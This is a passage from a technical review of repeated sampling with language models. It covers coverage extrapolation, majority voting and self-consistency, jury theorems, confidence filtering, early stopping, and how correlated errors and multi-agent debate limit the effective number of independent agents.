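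Singh and Singh calculated how much uncertainty this leaves in Brown and colleagues' data. The ranges below contain every value of coverage at 1,000 attempts that is consistent with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Measured coverage at 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
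| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8–96.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

The results for 64 attempts are encouraging, but all the ranges ignore chance variation because they assume an unlimited supply of similar problems. Real benchmarks often have only about a hundred. For the smaller model on MATH with 16 attempts, a deliberately cautious calculation that allows for chance gives a range of 58% to almost 100%.

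Singh and Singh also fitted a Beta distribution to the results of 64 attempts. The fit overstated failure at 1,000 attempts by between 6% and 43% on MATH and CodeContests, but understated it by a factor of about 200 on GSM8K. The larger Llama model had solved one GSM8K problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth distribution that fits the easy problems assigns almost no probability to a single very hard one. Singh and Singh therefore recommend separately reporting the measured coverage, the range compatible with the data, and any forecast that depends on an assumed distribution.

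Statisticians face the same difficulty when they predict how many new species further sampling would find. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) can make predictions for slightly larger samples with few assumptions, but has to assume a power law for the rarest species to make them for much larger samples.

Coverage can also help predict how larger models will do with a single attempt. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits one formula across several model sizes and numbers of attempts to make this forecast. The formula's predictions generally beat the baseline, although the paper's main method did better.

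### What moves the curve

A stronger model has a higher p on most problems. When p is small, the chance that all k attempts fail depends almost entirely on the product pk, so multiplying every p by ten has the same effect as running ten times as many attempts. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape, which would explain why Brown and colleagues' curves for models of one family have nearly the same shape but different positions.

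The match is only approximate, however. In Schaeffer and colleagues' fits for Pythia on MATH, the exponent b rises from 0.194 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). By these fits, going from 20% to 40% coverage takes about 7.5 times as many attempts for Pythia-160M but only 4.6 times as many for the largest model. So larger models seem to have proportionally fewer problems with success rates very close to zero. This trend may not continue indefinitely. In the simplified mathematical model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), once the system has learned enough, the hardest instances alone determine the exponent, and further training data does not change it.

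Reinforcement learning can also raise the average p while lowering p towards zero on some problems, as happened with ProRL. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* therefore recommends reporting the whole curve.

The value of p also depends on the prompt, the limit on response length and other settings. Varying the prompt across attempts therefore makes it more likely that some of them have a reasonable p. Suppose one prompt gives p = 0.1 and another gives p = 0.001, but we don't know which is better. Using one prompt chosen at random for 100 attempts solves the problem about 55% of the time, while making 50 attempts with each prompt solves it 99.5% of the time.

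Sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, has a related effect. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the attempts are nearly identical and extra ones add almost nothing. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, including unusual approaches that may solve a hard problem, but also causes more mistakes on easy ones. Chen and colleagues found that one of their Codex models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Bay and Yearick propose a larger test of temperature and prompt variety, with at least 256 attempts per problem at each setting, but have not run it.

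Someone with many problems and a single budget can also solve more of them by choosing how to allocate attempts. Meir and colleagues compared working on each problem until the model solves it with taking turns, which gives every unsolved problem one attempt per round. In the Beta(0.2, 0.8) example, a fresh problem has a 20% chance of being solved on the next attempt, while one that has already failed ten times has a 1.8% chance. Whenever b is below 1, a randomly chosen problem takes an infinite number of attempts on average, and the number of problems solved by finishing each before starting the next grows only as t^b, where t is the total number of attempts. With taking turns, the number solved grows in proportion to t for as long as fresh problems last. Meir and colleagues proved that no other way of allocating independent attempts does better when the difficulties are unknown in advance.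 In their experiments, which included SWE-bench Lite, taking turns reached the same coverage at a substantially lower cost. Taking turns does not help someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

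## Choosing an answer by majority vote

When there is no verifier to pick out the correct attempts, the usual substitute is a majority vote. It works when wrong attempts give different answers, so that the right answer gets the most votes even if most attempts are wrong.

### Self-consistency and "More Agents Is All You Need"

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Chain-of-thought prompting, the usual practice then, used a few worked examples to get the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Decoding took the most likely token at every step, producing a single solution. Wang, Wei and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions from the model, ignored the reasoning and returned the most common final answer.

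On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need common sense, the model's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. On a task that requires joining the last letters of four words, it scored zero with or without voting.

*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to more kinds of task, with up to 40 "agents". In the main experiments, each agent was a separate attempt made without seeing the others' work. The table gives accuracy with one attempt and with a majority vote over 40 attempts.

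| Task | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 35% → 59% | 54% → 74% | 73% → 85% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 3% → 9% | 5% → 11% | 29% → 39% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 42% → 51% | 55% → 60% | 59% → 70% |
| Tracking pieces in a chess game | 14% → 18% | 12% → 13% | 51% → 55% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 14% → 18% | 24% → 33% | 67% → 73% |

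Voting helped in every case, and on GSM8K the smaller Llama model with 40 votes beat the larger one with a single attempt. But the title is an overstatement, because the larger Llama model scored 11% on MATH even with 40 votes, well below the 29% that GPT-3.5 Turbo got with one attempt.

The models used in *More Agents Is All You Need* are now old, and a model that is nearly always right gains little from a vote. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) notes that if a model solves 98% of the problems in MATH-500 at the first try, one attempt is enough for most of them. On harder problems, newer models still gain. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) repeated the experiment on mathematics with up to 25 agents and again found an improvement. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised Qwen3-8B's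 accuracy on the AIME 2025 contest from 68% to 82%, but required 511 extra attempts per question and 100 million extra tokens.

### Condorcet's theorem and the most common answer

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct, and has two conditions:

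- Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.
- The voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time. If the voters all copy one another, a group of 100 is right no more often than a single voter.

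Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two conditions, that each vote is more likely right than wrong and that votes are independent, are in fundamental tension. For example, a language model's fresh attempts at any one question are independent, but on some questions its success rate, p, is below one half. A model that is right 70% of the time on average may therefore have p above one half on most questions and far below it on the rest.

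With more than two possible answers, a large vote can be right even when p is below one half, because the winner is almost certain to be whichever answer the model gives most often. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time will get it by a large vote if its mistakes are spread over dozens of wrong numbers. But in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 gave the right answer to one question 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. On that question, a vote of 25 has only about a 12% chance of being right, and a vote of 100 less than 1%.

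As the number of votes grows, the accuracy of majority voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. About a hundred votes usually get close to that limit, which is why the voting curves that Brown and colleagues measured levelled off much earlier than coverage.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

More votes help on questions where the right answer is the most common one and hurt on the others. Accuracy on a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question can therefore be higher with a few votes than with many.

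Suppose every question has two possible answers. The model is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.45 on the other 40%.

| Votes | Accuracy on the easy 60% | Accuracy on the hard 40% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 72% |
| 3 | 97% | 43% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 76% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 31% | 72% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 16% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

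Accuracy peaks at five votes. By 25 votes the whole gain has gone, and beyond that voting does worse than a single attempt.

Chen, Davis and colleagues worked out why the peak comes so early. Two extra votes can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote. Going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 changes the chance of a correct result on a question by

C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1)

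The last factor is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. The middle factor determines how fast the effect fades. For the easy questions p(1 − p) is 0.09, and for the hard ones it is 0.2475, so the gains on the easy questions run out while the losses on the hard ones continue. If s is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the easy and hard ones, the best number of votes is about

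K* = 2 × log[s(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − s)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

In the example, this is 2 × log(12) / log(2.75), or 4.9. The formula applies only to mixtures whose accuracy rises and then falls. In other mixtures, accuracy rises steadily, falls steadily, or falls and then rises.

Chen, Davis and colleagues also saw this pattern in practice when they had GPT-3.5 judge 500 factual claims from the AVERITEC benchmark, choosing among four verdicts. Accuracy first rose and then declined as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose on claims where the right verdict was the most common one and fell on the rest. A curve fitted to results with up to 100 votes closely matched the measured accuracy at other numbers of votes, so a developer could use a small trial to find a good number of votes.

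Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proposed a more cautious jury theorem, in which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Large sets of samples from a language model are also fallible, but they need not be better than small ones. The theorem relies on premises about the voters that a model may not meet, as the example with 60% and 40% shows.

One remedy is to decide for each question whether to vote at all, as *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) does with small models. Skipping the vote also saves more computation than ending it early.

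### Weighted votes and confidence filtering

A vote could be more accurate if right answers counted for more. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two answers. An ordinary vote needs about 40 attempts to be right 90% of the time. If right votes counted double, five attempts would be enough, because two right votes would outweigh three wrong ones. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses similar reasoning to justify asking the model to rate its confidence in each attempt and weighting the votes by those ratings.

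Weights that track correctness are hard to find. Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted each solution by the probability that the model gave it, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K this way and 74.4% with equal votes. The model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions, so the weights carried almost no information about which were correct.

Fu and colleagues got better results by looking at only part of each solution. Their method, DeepConf, measures how strongly the model favours some tokens over others at each step. One version averages this confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, since reasoning often goes wrong towards the end. It then keeps the 10% of 512 attempts with the highest confidence and takes a weighted vote among them.

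| Model and contest | One attempt | Vote of 512 | Vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The 99.9% score is a gain of only about one question over an ordinary vote, because AIME 2025 has 30 questions. On HMMT, another mathematics contest, filtering lowered the same model's score by 4 points. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model is confidently wrong. They recommend the safer choice of keeping 90% of the attempts, but this usually makes little difference.

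The gains may also require a very large pool of attempts. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar filters on 128 attempts per question and found that they barely changed the vote's result, except when keeping only 10% of the attempts left too few votes.

### Stopping a vote early

If the first several attempts agree, the rest are probably unnecessary. A rule called Adaptive-Consistency compares the leading answer with the runner-up after each attempt. The rule treats the leader's true share of the votes between the two as unknown and stops once the probability that this share is above one half reaches a chosen threshold (*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, 2026). With v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. At a 95% threshold, four identical answers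 are enough to stop, since the probability is then 97%. If one attempt disagrees, the leader needs six votes.

According to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, this rule used up to 7.9 times fewer attempts while losing less than 0.1% in accuracy. The saved attempts can also be used on other questions. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes methods that share one budget of attempts among many questions and give more to the uncertain ones.

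A stopping rule can also use confidence. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an answer's score by C whenever an attempt gives that answer with confidence C. An attempt that gives a different answer multiplies the score by the remaining confidence, 1 − C, divided equally among the alternatives. Suppose the only possible answers are 40 and 42, two attempts give 40 with confidence 0.55 each, and one gives 42 with confidence 0.9. The score for 40 is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03 and the score for 42 is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 0.18, so 42 wins even though more attempts gave 40.

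Over five benchmarks, the version that used DeepConf's measure of confidence needed 6.7 attempts per question on average and scored 72.5%. A full vote of 16 attempts scored 73.0%, and Adaptive-Consistency scored 72.6% with 8.6 attempts. The confidence rule saved the fewest attempts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It used 12.4 attempts there and lost 2 points of accuracy. Using a reward model's scores as the confidence reduced the number of attempts on GSM8K to 1.25 per question and slightly raised accuracy, but on AIME 2024 it cut accuracy from 77.3% to 66.7%.

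Early stopping reduces computation more reliably than it reduces waiting time. With enough hardware, all 16 attempts in an ordinary vote can run at once, whereas with early stopping, some attempts must finish before the rule can determine whether to run more. Early stopping also doesn't make the answer more trustworthy. Adaptive-Consistency estimates whether the leading answer will stay ahead, and a wrong answer can stay ahead if the model produces it often enough.

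### Consensus and verification

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, argue that for questions without a verifier, more votes mostly increase agreement rather than accuracy. They asked each of five open-weight models every question 25 times, and also pooled the 125 votes per question. The questions were yes/no or true/false and covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge (from Humanity's Last Exam) and events after the models' training data ended.

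No voting method consistently beat a single attempt. On factual questions, a majority vote raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% but left GPT-OSS-120B at 80%. On the expert questions, it lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 11.7% to 8.7%. On the forecasts, every method performed at about chance level. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence didn't help, because stated confidence predicted agreement with other attempts about as well as it predicted correctness.

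They also tried a rule designed for cases where the majority is wrong. Each voter answers and then predicts how the others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect nearly everyone to agree. The 20% who know it is Harrisburg expect most people to say Philadelphia. On average the group predicts 92% support for Philadelphia, so its actual 80% falls short and the rule picks Harrisburg. The rule works only if a minority knows the right answer and expects the majority to get it wrong. The models seldom included such a minority, and on the expert questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time.

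The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. The study used only 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind, too few to rule out gains of several points. Humanity's Last Exam was also built by rejecting questions that leading models could answer, so scores below 50% on its yes/no questions partly reflect that selection. Two-way questions are in one respect the least favourable case for voting, because all the wrong votes must go to the same answer, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider them the most favourable. Their basic prompt also asked for just a yes or no, whereas self-consistency compares answers that the model reaches by writing out different lines of reasoning.

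Voting raised accuracy without a verifier in experiments by Wang, Wei and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues. This counts against the claim by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that voting succeeds in mathematics because verifiers can filter out wrong answers. Agreement is decent evidence when the model's mistakes are scattered among many possible wrong answers, but even then it can mislead. In their own tests on MATH, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common answer was wrong on between 4% and 26% of problems, depending on the model. On those problems, a single answer accounted for 65–87% of the wrong attempts.

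More votes don't fix such shared mistakes, so Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, count an effective number of agents instead of the actual number. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* also finds that agreement doesn't prove an answer is true. It suggests treating agreement as a sign that a question needs further checking, by looking up evidence, using tools or asking a person.

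### Work with no answer to count

Wang, Wei and colleagues note that when answers can't match exactly, a vote needs another good way to measure whether two outputs agree. Such measures exist for short programs. Li, Zhang and colleagues returned the program whose text was most similar to all the others. AlphaCode grouped programs by their outputs, which is closer to a real vote but requires running them all on the same inputs. This is much harder for a large software project, where two good solutions may change different files and offer different functions to the rest of the code.

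Majority voting is almost useless for proofs because every attempt to prove a given theorem ends with the same statement, even if each attempt contains a different error. Comparing the steps would not reliably identify a valid proof either, since two valid proofs may have no steps in common. A research plan has no final answer, and picking the plan most like the others would favour the most conventional one. Models can instead vote on which proof or plan is best, but each voter then acts as a verifier, so the result depends on how well it can judge the work.

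## Shared mistakes and the effective number of agents

Adding agents to a vote helps only if they make different mistakes, which is why Condorcet's theorem assumes that they err independently. Researchers measure how much the mistakes overlap by the correlation of errors, ρ, which is 0 if one agent's mistake on a problem doesn't make another's more likely and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. They use ρ to calculate an effective number of agents, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the actual team.

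### How correlation limits a team

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people sampled from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna derive it for agents as follows. Suppose each of N agents is right with probability p and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of one agent's score is p(1 − p). If the agents were independent, the variance of their average score would be p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks towards zero as the team grows. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, it is instead

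[p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The effective number is the size of the independent team whose average would have this variance:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Agents | N_eff if ρ = 0.01 | N_eff if ρ = 0.1 | N_eff if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna also roughly estimate the accuracy of a majority vote between two answers from N_eff. If each agent is right 70% of the time on average, a very large team is right about 92% of the time when ρ is 0.1, but only about 73% of the time when ρ is 0.5.

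### Independent attempts with correlated errors

Across a set of problems, fresh attempts by one model tend to fail together because a hard problem is hard for every copy. Their errors are independent only for a given problem.

Suppose half the problems are hard, and a model has a 90% chance of solving each easy problem and a 10% chance of solving each hard one. On any given problem, a failed first attempt doesn't change the chance that the second fails. But if you don't know which kind of problem it is, a failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and the chance that a second attempt fails rises from 50% to 82%. If p is the chance of solving a problem and p̄ is its average, the correlation ρ between attempts across problems is the variance of p divided by p̄(1 − p̄). In this example ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so any number of attempts counts as at most about 1.6 independent ones.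 For the Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution used earlier, ρ is 0.5 and the limit is two.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how errors correlate within and between 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the deviations of its attempts from its average answer were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). But the average errors of two different models on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65, even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions. Averaging more attempts therefore reduces the random scatter but not the error the models share.

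Bertalanič and Fortuna blur the distinction between correlation on a fixed question and correlation across a whole test. They write that independent attempts have ρ = 0, so that N_eff = N, which holds only for a fixed question. Across one multiple-choice test, they measured a correlation of 0.96 between agents that had not yet communicated.

### What the ceiling does not limit

The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to votes and averages, which can't remove a mistake that most of the agents share, but not to coverage, which needs only one correct attempt. In the Beta example, a thousand attempts count as two independent ones in an average, yet they raise coverage from 20% to 78%.

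*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap with 15 different models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Coverage depends on how often all the models are wrong at once, and the correlations between pairs of models don't determine this. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In the first case, either all three are wrong or exactly one is. In the second, either none is wrong or exactly two are. Each case has four possible patterns of errors, all equally likely. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both cases, but coverage is 75% in the first and 100% in the second.

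In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models on 330 MATH-500 problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. At least one model solved the other 94.8%, while the best single model solved 83.6%.

Chen also found that multiple-choice tests can make coverage look better than it is. When the models could choose from a list of answers, at least one model got each of 79 graduate-level science questions right. When the options were removed, there were ten questions that no model got right. When dozens of models choose from four options, one may well guess right, so some of the 98.4% on Colombian law may also come from guessing.

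### The Ringelmann effect in teams of up to 30

Agents that communicate can become more alike than agents that work separately. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 study of rope-pulling found that larger groups pulled with less force per person.

Their teams of up to 30 agents worked on 724 multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Hard), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, also multiple-choice) and 1,017 word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard). Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. The material it read before revising depended on the condition:

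- In debate, it read the answers and brief reasoning of all the other agents.
- In self-correction, it read only its own previous response, laid out as if it came from a teammate.
- In the noise condition, it read responses to unrelated questions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna allow the correlation to change with the size of the team, using the rule ρ = cN^(−β). Putting this into the formula gives

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

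If β = 0, the correlation is the same at every team size and N_eff levels off at 1/c, which they call a hard ceiling. For β between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c, but more slowly than the team. If β is 1 or more, N_eff grows in proportion to the team. None of their 44 combinations of model, test and condition came close to proportional growth.

The rule fitted all 44 combinations closely. When fitted to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, it predicted N_eff for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5–12%, depending on the model.

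For their main results, they calculated N_eff as 2^H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the team's answers. Thirty identical answers give an N_eff of 1, an even split between two answers gives 2, and thirty different answers give 30. The table shows the results for 30 agents running Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
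| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

Under debate, N_eff had a hard ceiling on all three tests, at about 1.2 on the multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on GSM-Hard. Without debate, β on GSM-Hard was about 0.25, so doubling a large team would raise N_eff by only about a fifth.

These figures are a poor measure of how much evidence a team has. Thirty agents that all gave the right answer would count as one. N_eff can't exceed four when there are four options, so a hard ceiling on the multiple-choice tests was inevitable. On GSM-Hard, the measure overstates the evidence because varied wrong answers raise it. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead used the correlation between agents' correctness, GSM-Hard had a hard ceiling between 1.1 and 1.4 in every condition.

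Bertalanič and Fortuna provide better evidence that debate itself makes agents err together. On MMLU-Hard, they adjusted the correlation between agents' errors for the difficulty of each question, measured before any communication. The remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after noise.

The cause seems to be conformity. In teams of ten on MMLU-Hard, agents with a wrong answer switched to a correct majority's answer 89% of the time, but agents with the right answer also switched to a wrong majority's answer 60% of the time. Debate therefore corrected more mistakes than it introduced, but it also made the agents' answers more alike. On GPQA, all 30 agents gave the same wrong answer on 48% of the questions after debate, compared with 11% after noise. A perfect verifier would have no right answer to select on those questions, so debate can reduce coverage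 as well as the value of a vote.

Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers slows their convergence on a common answer but doesn't stop it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each exposure to a teammate with the most common answer removes a fixed fraction of the remaining disagreement, so the final level of agreement depends on the number of teammates each agent reads multiplied by the number of rounds. Consistent with this, reading one teammate for six rounds on GSM-Hard led to about the same agreement as reading two for three rounds. The match was looser when there was only one round.

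Debate didn't improve accuracy more than self-correction, even though its prompts used roughly ten times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, a single agent scored 10.0%, thirty debating agents 26.4% and thirty self-correcting agents 28.2%. On the other two tests, neither method gained more than about 3 points. The improvement on GSM-Hard therefore came mostly from giving agents another try. Another try may help less in normal use, because the prompt made agents state their answers before their reasoning, so ordinary models gave their first answers without writing out any reasoning.

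Most of these tests used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and none gave the agents tools. Under debate, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an even lower N_eff than the 7-billion one (1.24 versus 1.79 on GSM-Hard). This may be partly because the larger model was right more often. Bertalanič and Fortuna predict that the strongest models would gain almost nothing from debating, but they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a single agent.

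### Whether stronger models err more alike

Combining models from different companies instead of using copies of one model has limited benefit, because these models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

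Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but accuracy made a larger difference. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Agreement was about 13 points higher when both models' accuracy was one standard deviation above average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if they err independently. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this kind of chance agreement and also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement:

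CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that CAPA was higher when the models were more accurate. They doubt that question difficulty explains the trend, because harder questions raised CAPA only slightly.

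Newer models show strong correlations too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%. But their correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

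Faulty labels could account for part of the increase. When a benchmark's official answer is wrong, accurate models may all give the right answer and be marked wrong together. If two judges each had a measured error rate of 8%, half from wrong labels that affect every judge and half from independent mistakes, the correlation between them would be about 0.48. The same faulty labels would raise the correlation far less for weaker judges, which make many mistakes of their own. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the small open models, where the effect should be smallest.

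Two studies of other tasks reached different results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters will have put its probability too low. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.90 among eight weaker models. One pair of models on 62 questions is weak evidence against the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found across many models, but it suggests that strong models need not share most of their errors.

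### Ways to restore variety

Different prompts, roles, training or models could all make agents less alike. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in teams of 2 to 16 agents. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave some agents personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

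They measured variety with K*, which needs no right answers (and has nothing to do with the best number of votes, which had the same symbol earlier). An embedding model first turns each agent's full response into a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar responses have vectors pointing in similar directions. Yang and colleagues put the cosine similarities between the vectors into a matrix and divide it by the number of responses. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix add up to 1, and

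K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ

K* is 1 when all n responses are identical and n when they are completely dissimilar. For two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.9, K* is about 1.2.

On ARC, a set of school science questions, majority voting gave these results:

| Team | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
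| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas alone raised K* more than different models did, but hardly improved accuracy. The personas seem to have changed how the agents wrote more than which mistakes they made. K* therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a team's vote will improve, although Yang and colleagues found that it generally rose with accuracy.

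In their main result, two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7% with voting, while 16 identical agents scored 65.3%. The two agents probably didn't match the 16 by pooling independent evidence, because if a coin toss settles ties, a vote of two is right exactly as often as its members are on average. They may instead have had better prompts or a better mix of models. With more agents, the most varied teams reached 76.9%, while the identical teams never passed 65.5%. But the figure for identical teams is an average over the three models, so it doesn't show whether the varied teams beat identical teams of the best model.

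In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, mixing models was the only remedy that raised the ceiling on the effective number of agents, N_eff. Replacing an all-Qwen team with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents raised the fitted ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.7 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA. N_eff still levelled off, because β stayed at zero. With 30 agents, the mixed team was clearly more accurate than the Qwen team only on GSM-Hard (32.0% against 26.4%), and it was much less accurate on MMLU-Hard (44.5% against 57.9%). These comparisons are rough because the mixed team answered only a sample of the questions.

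Weaker models in a mixed team can outvote a stronger one and lower the team's accuracy. Chen tried all 455 trios from 15 models on a hard multiple-choice test, and their majority votes scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member. Mixing worked better when the models had similar accuracy. Votes from different models then scored an average of 2.7 points higher than repeated attempts by the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between attempts by the same model. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

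Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which a higher effective number of judges didn't make up for less accurate members. Adding five small open judges to six stronger ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3%, even though its effective number was just 1.4.

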